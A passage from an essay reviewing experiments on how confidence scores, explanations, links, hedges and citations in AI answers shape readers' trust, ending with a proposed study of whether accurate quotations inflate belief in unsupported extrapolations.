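People who saw a score for each step opened links on only 32% of questions, compared with 56% for ordinary answers, and they also searched the web less. They accepted wrong answers just as often, about 52% of the time in both groups, and their overall accuracy was about the same. The scores made them less confident in their own answers but didn't help them find the mistakes. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%.

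Showing doubt in detail may make readers think someone has already checked the answer. But the scores in this experiment were the model's own estimates, which are often overconfident. A label such as "Mill never wrote this" doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and readers can understand it without medical training. The experiment isn't evidence that inference labels fail, but it is a good reason to test them before relying on them.

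Explanations are most like footnotes that only impress the reader. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with a reply from a fictional AI called Theta. They varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it gave links. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

An answer with an explanation is also longer, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of length. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favored longer and more detailed explanations, and they suggest that chatbots learned to supply them through preference tuning. Length complicates any test of the four requirements too, because an answer that meets all of them may be several times as long as a plain one, and readers might trust it more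 for that reason. A fair test would include a third answer that is just as long but has no citations, labels, rival readings or statements of uncertainty.

### When sources make readers more discerning

Links did better than explanations in the Theta experiment. They made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, so people's trust was better warranted. Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of the linked sites may have mattered more than their content, since participants usually didn't open the links. But credibility alone should have made wrong answers more convincing too, so some participants probably did learn something from the links.

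*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots that analyze data. The citations it tests open a small window showing the analytic steps behind a claim. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than without any explanation. In another, they appeared to rate incorrect claims as less accurate. For incorrect claims, the citations worked better than showing people the computer code, perhaps because the window was easier to follow.

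Making evidence easier to reach generally seems to help. Warren and colleagues put the evidence in boxes on the same screen as the AI's verdict, where one click revealed it. Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as their most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right. They used it less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed weak. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites other research in which people engaged more with sources they could open from a dropdown button. An answer about Mill could show the full paragraph the same way, instead of sending the reader to another page.

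People also relied less on Theta's wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves than when the explanations were consistent or absent. Presenting two named scholars' rival readings might have a similar effect, by showing readers that the same passage can support opposite verdicts. Nobody has tested this, and readers could also take the two names as a sign that the answer is thorough.

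A hedge may also prompt readers to check the source. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found that adding "I'm not sure but" raised the rate of source checking from 30% to 70%. When people checked, they accepted 58% of answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was irrelevant. The study had only six participants, so it justifies little more than running a proper experiment. If the result holds up, it would contrast with the effect of scoring each reasoning step, which made people check less. Readers may think a full set of scores has settled the matter, whereas a short admission of doubt leaves them something to find out.

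### A correct quotation beside an unsupported verdict

None of these experiments involved a historical thinker. In the most encouraging ones, participants could open a link and find information that contradicted Theta when it was wrong. But a reader who opens Mill's *On Liberty* to check an answer's verdict on platforms will find the quotation, worded exactly as the answer gave it, and nothing about platforms.

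This suggests a hypothesis, which none of these studies tested, that a correct citation makes readers trust the unsupported step beside it more. The corn-dealer passage supports neither verdict on the woman who posted about her supermarket, so confirming that Mill wrote it shouldn't change a reader's confidence in either. If the hypothesis is right, the reader's confidence will rise anyway. Checking the citation could then make matters worse, because a reader who finds that the passage is genuine may feel that she has verified the whole answer.

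Users in *Search Arena* also gave credit for citations that didn't back the claim, which gives the hypothesis some support. Links had a very small effect in Li and Aral's experiment, which suggests that any such credit may be modest. Readers also know that Mill lived before social media, which should put some of them on guard. The effect would probably be stronger for a question like Einstein's view of Israel today, where the cited passage and the verdict seem to be about the same thing.

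The effect of scholarly form may also depend on whether the reader likes the verdict. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers to political questions about 0.3 points more than other answers, and they suspect that people ask such questions in ways that fit what they already believe. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), some participants ignored explanations when they felt sure of their own knowledge. A user with firm opinions about censorship might judge a verdict attributed to Mill by whether they agree with it, regardless of whether it has a footnote.

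Clicking a citation now takes readers to the strongest step in an argument, and developers could try to make clicking lead to the weakest step too. In the data-analysis chatbot, a citation opened the reasoning behind a claim. In an answer about Mill, clicking the sentence about platforms could open its weakest step, the bridge premise that a post is like a newspaper article, along with the best objection to it.

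To test the hypothesis, researchers would need ratings of each sentence instead of the whole answer. They could write 20 answers about several thinkers, with one accurate quotation and one extrapolation in each answer. Specialists would first rate how well the stated reasons support each extrapolation. Readers would then see the answer with no footnote, with a footnote on the quotation, or with the footnote and a label that states the bridge premise. All three versions should be the same length. Researchers would require a random half of the readers who get footnotes to open them, to separate the effect of checking from the traits of people who tend to check.

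If a correct citation makes readers trust the inference beside it more, they will believe the extrapolations more after opening the footnote, including those the specialists rated as weak. If the labels work, readers will believe the weak extrapolations less and the quotations as much as before.
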